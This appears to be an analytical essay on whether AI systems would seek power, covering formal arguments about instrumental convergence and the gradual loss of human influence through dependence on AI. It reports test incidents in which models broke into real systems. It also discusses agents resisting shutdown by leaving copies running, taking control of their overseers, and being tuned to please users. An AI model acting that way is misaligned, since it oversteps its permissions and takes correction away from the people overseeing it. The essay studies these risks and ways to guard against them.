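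The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the thesis in a six-step argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) presents the steps as claims about what will happen by 2070.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI agents powerful enough to matter.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the goals people intend will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, whose goals are wrong but which still look attractive to use.
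4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will continue until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

An argument with six steps can be weak even if each step looks strong. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be only about 26%.

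Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps of Carlsmith's argument. If power helps with most goals, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to seek power, and an agent with the wrong goal will probably have a reason to seek it too. Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". None of his steps requires a machine to enjoy power or value it for its own sake.

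### Whether a functional goal is enough

A thermostat has a functional goal, and power would help it achieve that goal. If it controlled the building's electricity supply, it could keep the office at 20 degrees during shortages by cutting off the lifts. It does not seek this control because it has no information about the supply, cannot compare plans, and can do nothing except turn a heater on and off. To seek power, a system with a functional goal must also predict the results of its actions, use those predictions to choose what to do, and be able to take some action that would gain it power. Its goal must also extend far enough into the future for the power to be useful.

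Clark describes the requirement as goal-directedness, meaning that a system behaves approximately as if it were maximising some score. This requires neither consciousness nor malice. But Clark's calculations also assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes, that its preferences never run in circles, and that it weighs outcomes by their probabilities in a consistent way. Assuming all this is much stronger than assuming that the agent has a functional goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Clark acknowledges that the argument does not apply to such agents.

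Instrumental convergence may not apply to many other systems either. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, objects that most possible minds do not maximise anything in the usual sense. One can describe any behaviour as maximising something, even a stone's as maximising the time it spends lying where it is. But this description gives no reason to expect the stone to defend its position.

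Real systems could still become more like maximisers. Grace (2021) points out that a mathematical argument for consistent preferences cannot by itself change any creature. Something has to cause the change, such as an agent noticing that its inconsistency leaves it worse off, or a developer keeping whichever systems succeed. A purchasing agent that kept ordering and returning the same paper would waste its owner's money, so the owner would replace it. The owner might also replace an agent that was hard to correct, so this pressure doesn't only favour dangerous systems.

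In all these accounts, desires serve only to rank outcomes. Anyone who calls whatever ranks outcomes a "desire" will say that the argument assumes desires, while Searle would deny it. The objection that machines have no desires therefore defeats the argument only if it means that they do not plan for results. The evidence on whether language models consistently plan for results is mixed. They showed fairly consistent preferences in the studies by Mazeika, Wang and their colleagues, but Zhou and Ackerman found that such preferences did not make models work harder.

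### Turner's theorem in a small case

In 2021 Alex Turner and four co-authors, including Andrew Critch, proved a theorem about how often power is useful. Turner later suggested that training could make power-seeking a habit.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can either shut down for good or enter a room, from which it can go on to any one of three other end states and stay there. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and nobody knows its goal, so each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best for it. The robot has no special interest in survival, but it will enter the room with probability 3/4, because three of the four end states are reached through the room.

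Turner and his colleagues started from any goal and rearranged the values it gives to different outcomes, so they did not have to assume that all goals are equally likely. Suppose a robot values shutdown at 9 and the room's three end states at 5, 2 and 1, so it prefers to shut down. There are 24 ways to distribute these four values among the four states. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other 18. Any four different values give the same split, and in this sense most goals favour the room.

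The general theorem concerns a choice between two moves that lead to separate regions. If the options after one move include a copy of the options after the other, with the states relabelled, then the first move is best in at least as many rearrangements as the second. Turner and his colleagues also defined the power an agent has in a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

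Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now, and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward from $s$ onwards if the agent acts optimally. A reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only future reward, the fraction in front turns the total into an average over time, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the goals the agent might have. An agent has a lot of power in a state if, on average across possible goals, it could do well from there.

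Suppose the reward in each of the robot's end states is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, while the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

The theorem is about agents that always make the best choice, which no real system does. Clark cites two extensions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that many agents that choose less perfectly have similar tendencies, as long as someone could redirect them towards different goals. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that would have led to good behaviour in training, and argued that an agent with such a goal would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result assumes that training gives the agent one of these goals.

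Turner and his colleagues then conjectured that agents of this kind would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the theorem does not establish this. A robot that enters a room and stays switched on has not taken anything from anyone. An agent could also want power, in the theorem's sense, to save whales.

### Dreamland and the problem of counting

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each one, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, there are now 12 end states. Three of them are in the room, so the probability that the best one is there falls to 1/4.

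| | End states | Chance of containing the best one | Power, with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown** | 1 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| **Room, if the alternative is shutdown** | 3 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| **Dreamland** | 9 | 3/4 | 0.90 |
| **Room, if the alternative is Dreamland** | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |

The room is the same as before, but the robot will now probably go and count sheep forever. A defender of the argument could accept this conclusion, but then developers could easily remove the danger by providing a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. Or the defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the nine states are practically the same and value them equally. They would then count as one state, and the room's probability would return to 3/4. But Thorstad points out that this gives up on counting states. The result now depends on which differences the agent cares about,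 and therefore on its goals, which the theorem was meant to leave open.

The second reply is more plausible, and it weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. People build agents to win chess games, sell goods or find medicines, and different ways of counting sheep affect none of these goals. The defender can therefore still claim that most goals *of the kinds people give machines* are easier to achieve by staying switched on. Supporting that claim requires evidence about real goals, which a theorem cannot provide.

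Thorstad also objects to the rearranging. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be arranged in 24 ways, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. This is the same proportion as for the robot, but nobody would conclude that a passer-by has a 75% chance of committing a crime. Neither people nor trained machines get their values by a random draw.

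The comparison shows that the answer depends on training, so 3/4 can't be treated as a forecast. It doesn't show that training gives machines good values, and training has gone wrong in small ways. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but learned to put a bucket over its head, because its score depended on how many dry tomatoes it could see.

### Ranking power when the goal is unknown

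In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks when we could predict, without knowing an agent's goal, that it would choose the more powerful of two positions. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent could bring about.

If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent can never do worse by taking it. With some goals the agent will do better, so it is more likely to choose that position. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent could always do nothing, which would have much the same results as shutting down. Free information fits too, because an agent can ignore it. A resource such as money might improve an agent's prospects whatever it wanted. If so, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would choose to have it, and would accept at least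 a small risk to get it.

Most choices involve giving something up. Suppose four friends put the names of four films in a hat and watch whichever one they draw. Before the draw, one of them may either take out one slip or add two extra slips for a single film. Nora hates one film and likes the other three equally, while Karl likes one film and hates the rest.

| | Chance of a film they like if they take out a slip | Chance if they add two slips |
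|---|---|---|
| **Nora** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Karl** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nora should take out the film she hates, and Karl should add slips for the one he likes. Ranking the two options by power would not predict both choices. Tarsney uses an abstract version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

The main exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the goal, no position is better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more informative about an AI system with a good chance of taking over the world than about one with rivals of similar strength.

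Whether seizing power is worthwhile also depends on what the agent can get otherwise. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt to seize power is worth 0. If it can get 0.6 by cooperating with people, seizing power is worthwhile only if the attempt has more than a 60% chance of success. An agent that can get 0.95 by cooperating would need better than a 95% chance, but one that can get only 0.1 might try with a chance just above 10%. Taylor describes a similar distinction that Carlsmith has since drawn between "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, and the riskier kind.

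The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers agents with randomly selected desires, and finds only weak biases. Clark quotes Gallow's conclusion that such agents favour keeping their desires and making "choices which afford more choices later on", but are no more likely than not to promote their own survival. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could remove an agent's options as well as protect them, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

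Gallow's result makes the thesis a poor basis for confidently predicting doom, but it is not very reassuring. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But these probabilities describe agents whose goals are unknown, and developers will know at least something about the goals of the agents they train.

### Useful power and catastrophic power

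Thorstad's main objection is that writers on the subject move between three different claims.

- Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Carlsmith's argument needs the last claim, but most of the reasoning supports only the first. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because his concern for fairness, the law and other people's welfare outweighs his reasons to want the money.

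A defender could answer that misaligned agents are the ones that lack such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would hardly lead it to conquer the world. An agent would be catastrophic only if it placed far too little value on people keeping their power, or valued something else so much that nothing could outweigh it.

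Thorstad doubts that modern training will produce such extreme agents. As an example, he describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to a scenario from Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would consider doing this if it were a superintelligent computer with the same instruction. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

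This is good evidence that language models understand instructions much better than the machines in older thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about how they would act, since a model can answer a moral question correctly and still cut corners during a long task. Thorstad's distinction between the three claims is sound either way. Much of the dispute is now about whether an agent's other values would restrain it.

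Thorstad's desire for things besides money keeps him from robbing the bank. A machine that planned skilfully for one result and cared about nothing else would not have that restraint. This reverses the argument, often made by people who are not afraid of AI, that machines are safe because they want nothing.

### An argument from persistence

Clark tries to avoid the problems of counting by arguing that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to weaken human control over it. Goals take time to achieve. If people can switch the agent off or change its goal before it finishes, they may prevent it from succeeding.

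Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent, and there is a 10% chance that people will stop the agent before it succeeds. The agent's expected value is 0.90. If it could halve that chance, its expected value would rise to 0.95, whether its goal was to cure a disease or count grains of sand. Clark accepts that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. If every available way to halve the risk would lose the agent more than 0.05 of expected value in other ways, it has no reason to use any of them.

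Clark argues that a machine that aims at human welfare has no reason to exterminate people but might still want to control the few who can overrule it. Suppose it values the welfare of all 8 billion people equally and could raise its expected score by 1% of the maximum by taking control of its overseers. Even if this made the overseers' lives worthless, the loss would outweigh the gain only if there were more than 80 million of them, or 1% of humanity, which is far larger than any company's safety board. The calculation assumes that the machine's maximum score equals the total welfare of everyone alive, and Clark offers no evidence for this.

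The machine could make itself indispensable to its overseers without hurting them, or persuade them that every decision was sound, until human authority was "intact in form and idle in force". The insurance manager who signs every roster without reading it is in the same position through neglect, whereas Clark's machine would cause the situation deliberately. Someone looking at the manager's desk could not tell whether neglect or a machine's intent was the cause.

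Clark's argument applies only if the agent treats its goal as settled and thinks it has nothing to learn from correction. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them overrule it, because being overruled is evidence that it has made a mistake. If developers could build that uncertainty into an agent and maintain it, the incentive to resist correction could become an incentive to accept it.

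*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges another common assumption, that a rational agent will try to keep its goals. A person who gives up the ambition to become a pianist and stops practising isn't irrational, because practising was only a means to that ambition. The paper argues that an agent that abandons its goal likewise isn't failing to pursue it. This is a good reply to the claim that changing goals is irrational. It works less well when an agent can see that other people are about to change its goal, because it still has the old goal while it decides whether to stop them.

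### Whether the concept is coherent

In a criticism published in October 2026, Arepo thinks that these refinements cannot save the thesis. Writers have defined instrumental convergence so loosely, in Arepo's view, that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction, and the definition probably cannot be repaired. Arepo compares the thesis to other sweeping predictions made without evidence, which have a poor record, and wants a framework based more closely on observed systems. Arepo describes this as the view of a non-expert after two or three hundred hours of study.

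The charge of incoherence goes too far. The online explainer *instrumental convergence* gives the example of finding a huge machine full of superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine was for, one could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such cables would be useful for many purposes. That inference from a common means to an unknown goal is intelligible. Tarsney's definitions are also exact enough to support proofs.

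Arepo's argument about prediction is stronger. Bostrom doesn't say how wide his "wide range" of goals is, and Tarsney's precise version makes no prediction about many choices. Gallow warns that the thesis could also become empty. If power just means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, even in a world where no machine ever sought control of anything. It is also easy to say, after an AI system has broken into a computer, that instrumental convergence predicted it, and Arepo criticises the use of the concept to explain the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. To test the thesis properly, its defenders would have to say beforehand which agents will seek which kinds of power, and in what circumstances they will not.

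### Models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's recent incidents show how hard it is to fit a real case to the thesis. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that the company began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI first disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. One Claude model had accessed an organisation's live database. Another had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

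Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. They also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as serious.

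The incidents support one part of Carlsmith's argument. The models gained access to systems without permission, and the task they were working on is enough to explain why, without any desire for power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models' conduct: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second is a small version of the fault that Russell illustrated with his coffee robot. This fault also weakens Thorstad's inference from GPT-4o's good answers, because models trained to be helpful and harmless still did harm when a task seemed to call for it.

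But the incidents are poor evidence that *most* goals lead to power-seeking. These were hacking tests, so breaking into systems was part of the job. A model that broke into a company's computers while translating a cookbook would be much better evidence. The incidents also don't show that the models wanted to keep their access once they had finished, or to gain any control over people. The models had also been told that everything was simulated. A person who fires a gun after hearing that it contains blanks may be reckless, especially if there are signs that the bullets are real, but has not set out to kill anyone.

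The false instruction cannot explain every such case. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

A remedy is possible before researchers settle what motivated the models. Taylor recommends focusing more on limiting what AI systems can do. A proper barrier between the test computers and the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, whatever caused the models' behaviour. The missing barrier was a human failure, and Anthropic blames its operational security as well as its models.

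### The two arguments compared

The argument from instrumental convergence assumes more about the machine, while the argument from influence without seeking assumes more about the people around it. Several popular objections therefore apply to only one of them. For example, evidence that AI agents have no stable goals would weaken Carlsmith's argument but would not affect the insurance office example, where the scheduler never had a goal concerning its own role. Good behaviour by AI systems counts against Carlsmith's argument but could strengthen the other, because people check well-behaved systems less.

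| | Instrumental convergence | Influence without seeking |
|---|---|---|
| **What the system needs** | a goal, the ability to plan, and a way to gain power | enough usefulness for people to rely on it |
| **What people do** | give it the wrong goal and fail to stop it | hand over decisions and stop checking them |
| **Does it require a desire for power as such?** | no | no |
| **What would count against it** | capable agents leave power alone even when it would help with their tasks | people can still check and replace the systems they rely on most |
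| **Objection: machines feel nothing** | misses | misses |
| **Objection: machines did not evolve a drive to dominate** | misses | misses |
| **Objection: AI systems have no stable goals** | hits | misses |
| **Objection: power is hard to rank without knowing the goal** | hits, except when near-absolute power is within reach | misses |
| **Objection: an agent's other values would restrain it** | hits, if training instils them | mostly misses |
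| **Objection: competition often punishes careless delegation** | mostly misses | hits |
| **Objection: AI will not become capable enough** | hits | hits the strong version, in which people lose control of whole societies |
| **Objection: people will notice and intervene in time** | hits, if the system cannot prevent it | hits, if they still know how to manage without the system |

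## Whether influence that no one sought can be taken back

The best objection to treating unsought influence as a grave danger is that people who come to regret it can apparently just take it back. A politician who is about to lose office campaigns, makes deals and sometimes cheats, but a program that does not want its position has no reason to do any of these things. If the directors of the insurance office had decided to delete the scheduler, it would not have tried to stop them.

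1. A system that did not seek its influence will not defend it.
2. If a system does not defend its influence, people can take it back.
3. If the system does serious harm, people will take it back.
4. Harm that people can end in this way is not a grave danger.
5. So influence that no one sought is not a grave danger.

### Gaining a position and keeping it

A system may gain its position without seeking it and still defend it afterwards. Suppose the office replaces its scheduler with an AI agent and tells the agent to make sure everyone gets paid on the last Friday of the month. The directors later decide to delete the agent the day before payday. An agent that can plan would predict that its deletion will delay people's pay, and it might ask for a postponement or leave a copy of itself running until Friday. It has the incentive to avoid shutdown that Turner's theorem describes, even though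 it has the job only because the directors assigned it.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.), one of the researchers who wrote the paper gives a related reason for interest in gradual disempowerment, which is that it makes a takeover more likely. An AI system that already runs the payroll, the power grid and the police database would need to seize less to take over.

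The objection therefore holds only for systems that would also do nothing to *keep* their influence, such as the scheduler and most software in use today.

### What it costs to go back

A system can be hard to remove even if it never defends itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make people lose power permanently, because they may still have the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only if they have no realistic way to reverse it, and in the insurance office, reversing it depended on the clerk.

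Suppose the scheduler's rosters are worse than handmade ones and cost the office a fixed extra sum every week in overtime and resignations. Directors who look one year ahead will go back to handmade rosters only if a year of these extra costs exceeds the cost of switching.

| | Cost of switching back | Weekly harm the directors will accept |
|---|---|---|
| **The clerk still makes some of the rosters** | €2,600 | up to €50 |
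| **The clerk has left** | €52,000 | up to €1,000 |
| **The program also sets budgets and feeds payroll** | €104,000 | up to €2,000 |

The program behaves the same way in all three rows, but in the last one it can do forty times as much harm as in the first before anyone removes it. If the directors looked ten years ahead, they would accept only €200 of harm a week in the last row, because they would pay for the switch once and the harm would continue. Dependence therefore protects a system best when the people in charge expect to change jobs within a year or two.

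Switching back can be much harder than anyone expected if skills have been lost. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary. It started again in 2015 because an enemy might interfere with satellite signals. Sailors elsewhere had kept using the method, so there were still people to teach it. American nuclear engineers had a harder time with Fogbank, a secret material in some of the country's warheads. When they needed more of it in the 2000s, their predecessors had left few records, and nearly everyone who had made it had retired or left. Learning to make it again took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

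Both organisations recovered, which supports the objection. But each had to recover only one skill, and everything around it still worked. A country that had automated its tax offices, courts and hospitals for a generation would have to recover many skills together. It would also need the things that produce skilled people, such as training courses and employers willing to hire beginners.

### GPT-4o and the people who defended it

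Users may resist the removal of an AI system even if the system itself does not. In early August 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 13% showed that the writer depended on GPT-4o for work. One creative professional called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". About 27% showed a personal attachment to the model as a friend or confidant, and 6% showed both. The full sample came from only 381 accounts, so it is evidence more about the campaigners than about ChatGPT's users in general.

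OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It then made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and announced that it would remove GPT-4o again.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| **August 2025** | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT for most users, then restores it for paying users |
| **13 February 2026** | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT |
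| **3 April 2026** | Business and education customers lose it in their custom chatbots |
| **23 October 2026** | OpenAI's date for ending outside developers' access to the earliest version |
| **14 January 2027** | OpenAI's date for ending their access to the later versions |

The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the January date from Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

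The campaign has continued. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on it, counts 23,930 signatures on one petition by October 2026. It also describes a February vigil at which more than thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters. The campaigners' only victory so far came in August 2025, and OpenAI has not answered their later demands.

No one has shown that GPT-4o had any part in planning this, but it did have qualities that made people want to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its removal. A company that trains a chatbot to earn its users' approval may also be unintentionally selecting for one that people will fight to keep.

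Even so, the episode supports the objection more than it undermines it. The protests delayed the removal by six months, and then OpenAI went ahead. By its own count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. The campaigners dispute what this figure shows, since free users could not select the model and ChatGPT often switched paying users to GPT-5 automatically. But OpenAI judged that it could do without the customers who objected, and it had a close substitute to offer them. It regularly withdraws models with much less protest. Batista (2026) reports in *Fim de uma era* that it switched off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 for developers on 23 October. A government trying to withdraw a system that paid pensions would face far more people with far more to lose, and might have no substitute ready.

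The protests also raised the question of who should be able to withdraw a system. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme and placed nearly 10% under user rights and AI governance, a theme that includes limits on a provider's power to change its models. OpenAI could take back GPT-4o's influence by withdrawing the model, but users could only ask the company to withdraw it or keep it. By Pettit's definition, a company that can withdraw a tool without regard to the people who rely on it dominates them. Making a system easy to remove may therefore protect people from the system but leave them subject to its owner's power.

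Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, so that anyone with suitable computers could run the model without relying on the company. But once enough people had copied the weights, nobody could withdraw the model, even if it turned out to do great harm.

### What societies have managed to withdraw

Societies have given up technologies they depended on heavily. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and by 2021 no country still sold leaded petrol for cars. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Even a standard that everyone follows can change. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967, although 83% of voters had rejected the idea in a referendum twelve years earlier.

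In all three cases people had something to change to. Drivers could buy unleaded petrol, manufacturers found other gases, and Swedish drivers could move to the right side of the road. The Swedish government could also require everyone to switch at the same moment, when no driver could have switched safely alone. People have had less success changing where they lacked both a good substitute and a common authority. Governments have known for decades that burning fossil fuels warms the climate, and the world still gets most of its energy from them.

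Leaded petrol also casts doubt on the premise that harm is not grave if people can end it. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s. Lead cannot want anything, but the companies that sold leaded petrol defended it for decades, and it damaged the health of several generations before the last country stopped using it.

Unlike these technologies, AI can take over some of the work of deciding whether to withdraw it. If officials use AI systems to collect evidence, draft laws and answer the public, they may need those same systems to find out whether they rely on AI too much.

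Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to think people will have time to act. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt AI decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons.

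Slow adoption probably helps hospitals and power stations avoid becoming dependent on AI. A hospital that takes ten years to introduce a system has time to notice its faults and keep staff in practice. However, the habits that slow down adoption also slow down removal, so the hospital might need another ten years to give the system up. An organisation can also come to depend on AI without formally adopting it. For example, a planning department may ban automated decisions while half its officers ask a chatbot what to decide.

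Kapoor and colleagues say that existing institutions give society stability but need serious reform. They also want resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI's risks, and call it the most neglected defence today. They are therefore mainly arguing about where to work on the danger, not denying it. Resilience would help people recover whether or not a system had sought its influence.

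### Whether AI would warn people in time

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes the fullest case that people would correct the process before it went too far. It argues that by the time a takeover or an AI-assisted coup became visible, it might be too late to resist, because somebody or something would be pushing hard for it to succeed. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to study what was happening and respond. If developers had solved alignment, so that AI systems did what their users intended, leaders could also ask truthful AI assistants whether they were about to lose control. The essay concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

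It also doubts that everyone would lose power, since people would still own the companies and governments could tax whatever the machines earned. The essay guesses that universal disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A critic in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' work likewise asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues".

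That is a strong reply to the most extreme scenarios, since voters notice hunger. It is a weaker reply to relative disempowerment, in which nobody goes hungry. If power ended up with a few dozen owners and officials, nearly everyone else would still have lost it. These critics agree that such concentration would be bad, but they consider it a different problem.

Whether warnings would work depends on whether people want to hear them. Another participant in the discussion proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies people's preferences cannot supply wisdom they lack. Someone may prefer not to think about a subject, or to keep a cherished belief, and an obedient assistant will respect that. A developer could build an assistant that insisted on unwelcome truths, but would then be deciding which of the user's preferences counted. Customers might also choose a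 more agreeable product, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked giving them false beliefs.

Another reply is that some people would listen and keep their share of influence over the future. If only 1% did, humanity's control might fall to a hundredth of what it had been, but this loss would happen only once. Few of the other 99% would be reassured, since they would have lost their share.

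A warning also has to reach people who can act on it together. Suppose two insurers both prefer to keep people in charge of claims, but each could gain customers by delegating the work to AI. Their yearly profits, in millions of euros, are as follows.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people in charge** | 6 | 2 |
| **Firm delegates** | 9 | 5 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by delegating, so both delegate and each earns 5, when each could have earned 6 if neither had delegated. If only one firm withdrew, its profit would fall to 2. Both firms fully understand this, so a truthful adviser could tell them nothing new.

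*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* answers that the main players would face such choices repeatedly, and that there are few of them. This helps. Suppose the insurers agree to keep people in charge, and each will delegate for good if it catches the other cheating. A cheat that goes undiscovered for $n$ years earns 9 in each of them and 5 a year after that. If a firm values next year's profit at $\delta$ times this year's, cheating does not pay as long as

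$$\frac{6}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; \frac{9(1-\delta^{n}) + 5\delta^{n}}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta^{n} \geq \frac{3}{4}$$

If the firms discover cheating within a year, the agreement holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.75, as it would be for most firms. If discovery takes three years, $\delta$ must be at least 0.91. If the cheat can drive its rival out of business before being caught, the threat of retaliation does not deter it. Coordination therefore depends heavily on how quickly each side can check what the other is doing.

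The essay then presents objections to its own argument, and one of the main difficulties is verification. Before trusting a promise made by another country's AI, a country would want its own AI to inspect the other's training data and code. The other country would refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets, and it would have no way to check that AI. The essay also considers a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and people who adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. It concludes that the threat is coherent and more convincing than expected, but still less likely than power-seeking by machines or people.

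*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* takes up the same objection. It describes eight simplified scenarios in which people permanently lose power even though they know how to build AI that lets them switch it off, and may also have superhuman advisers that do not scheme. People who know how to build an off switch may still not install one. The scenarios show that off switches and reliable advisers do not guarantee that people will keep power, but they cannot show how likely these failures are. Neither side has good evidence about that.

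On balance, the critics are right that slowness is an advantage, but it is a weaker reason for postponing work on the problem. While a change is still slow enough to study, clerks are already leaving and firms are no longer training their successors. Work on the problem should start during this period because skills are easiest to keep before anyone has lost them.

### What the remedies cost

The main remedy for power-seeking is to correct the system's goals and make sure it accepts further correction, a property called corrigibility. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* suggests that corrigible AI would deal with disempowerment too. The commenter compares using corrigible AI to having prosthetic legs, and ordinary AI agents to bearers who carry a person in a sedan chair. Someone with prosthetic legs chooses where to go, but still cannot walk without them and has a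 serious problem if the only manufacturer closes.

Dependence needs other remedies, and firms will often find them not worth the money. Suppose the insurance office keeps a clerk to make one week's rosters by hand every month, at a cost of €10,400 a year. Because the clerk would stay in practice, switching back would cost €10,400 instead of €104,000. That would save €93,600 if the office had to switch, so keeping the clerk is worth the cost only if the yearly chance of switching is above about 11% (10,400/93,600). Directors who put the chance at 5% would expect to save money by letting the clerk go.

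But if every office reasons this way, no experienced clerks will be left to hire, and switching back will cost each office more than €104,000. No office includes in its calculation what its decision costs the others. This is a good argument for requiring important services to keep some fallback, much as aviation authorities require pilots to practise for emergencies that most of them will never face.

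Competing providers are useful only if they fail at different times. If two services are each down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each service's failures come from a shared data centre, both will be down about 0.5% of the time, or almost two days a year. Two scheduling programs built on the same AI model may also make the same mistakes, so an office that compared their rosters would not notice them. Competition has a further drawback, since it is one of the pressures that lead firms to delegate.

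The simplest remedy, limiting what people may delegate, can also do the most harm. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may get no advice, and a city that keeps such cars off its roads will have more accidents. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and says that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

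These difficulties are a reason to delegate less where delegation would be harder to undo. A city can allow self-driving cars this year and ban them next year, as long as most adults can still drive. Closing its driving schools would be a bigger risk. Requiring a person to approve every decision may achieve less than these limits, since that person can end up as poorly informed as Lem's advisory board.

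| Measure | Against power-seeking | Against dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correcting a system's goals** | helps | does little, and may lead people to check less | research, testing and slower releases |
| **Limits on delegation** | helps, because the system can do less | helps, if a person really decides | slower work and benefits forgone |
| **Retained human skills** | helps people manage after a shutdown | helps | wages and practice time |
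| **Competing providers** | helps little, and may encourage careless releases | helps, unless the providers fail together | duplicate contracts and set-up |
| **Tested fallback procedures** | helps, because people can afford to use the off switch | helps | interruptions during tests |

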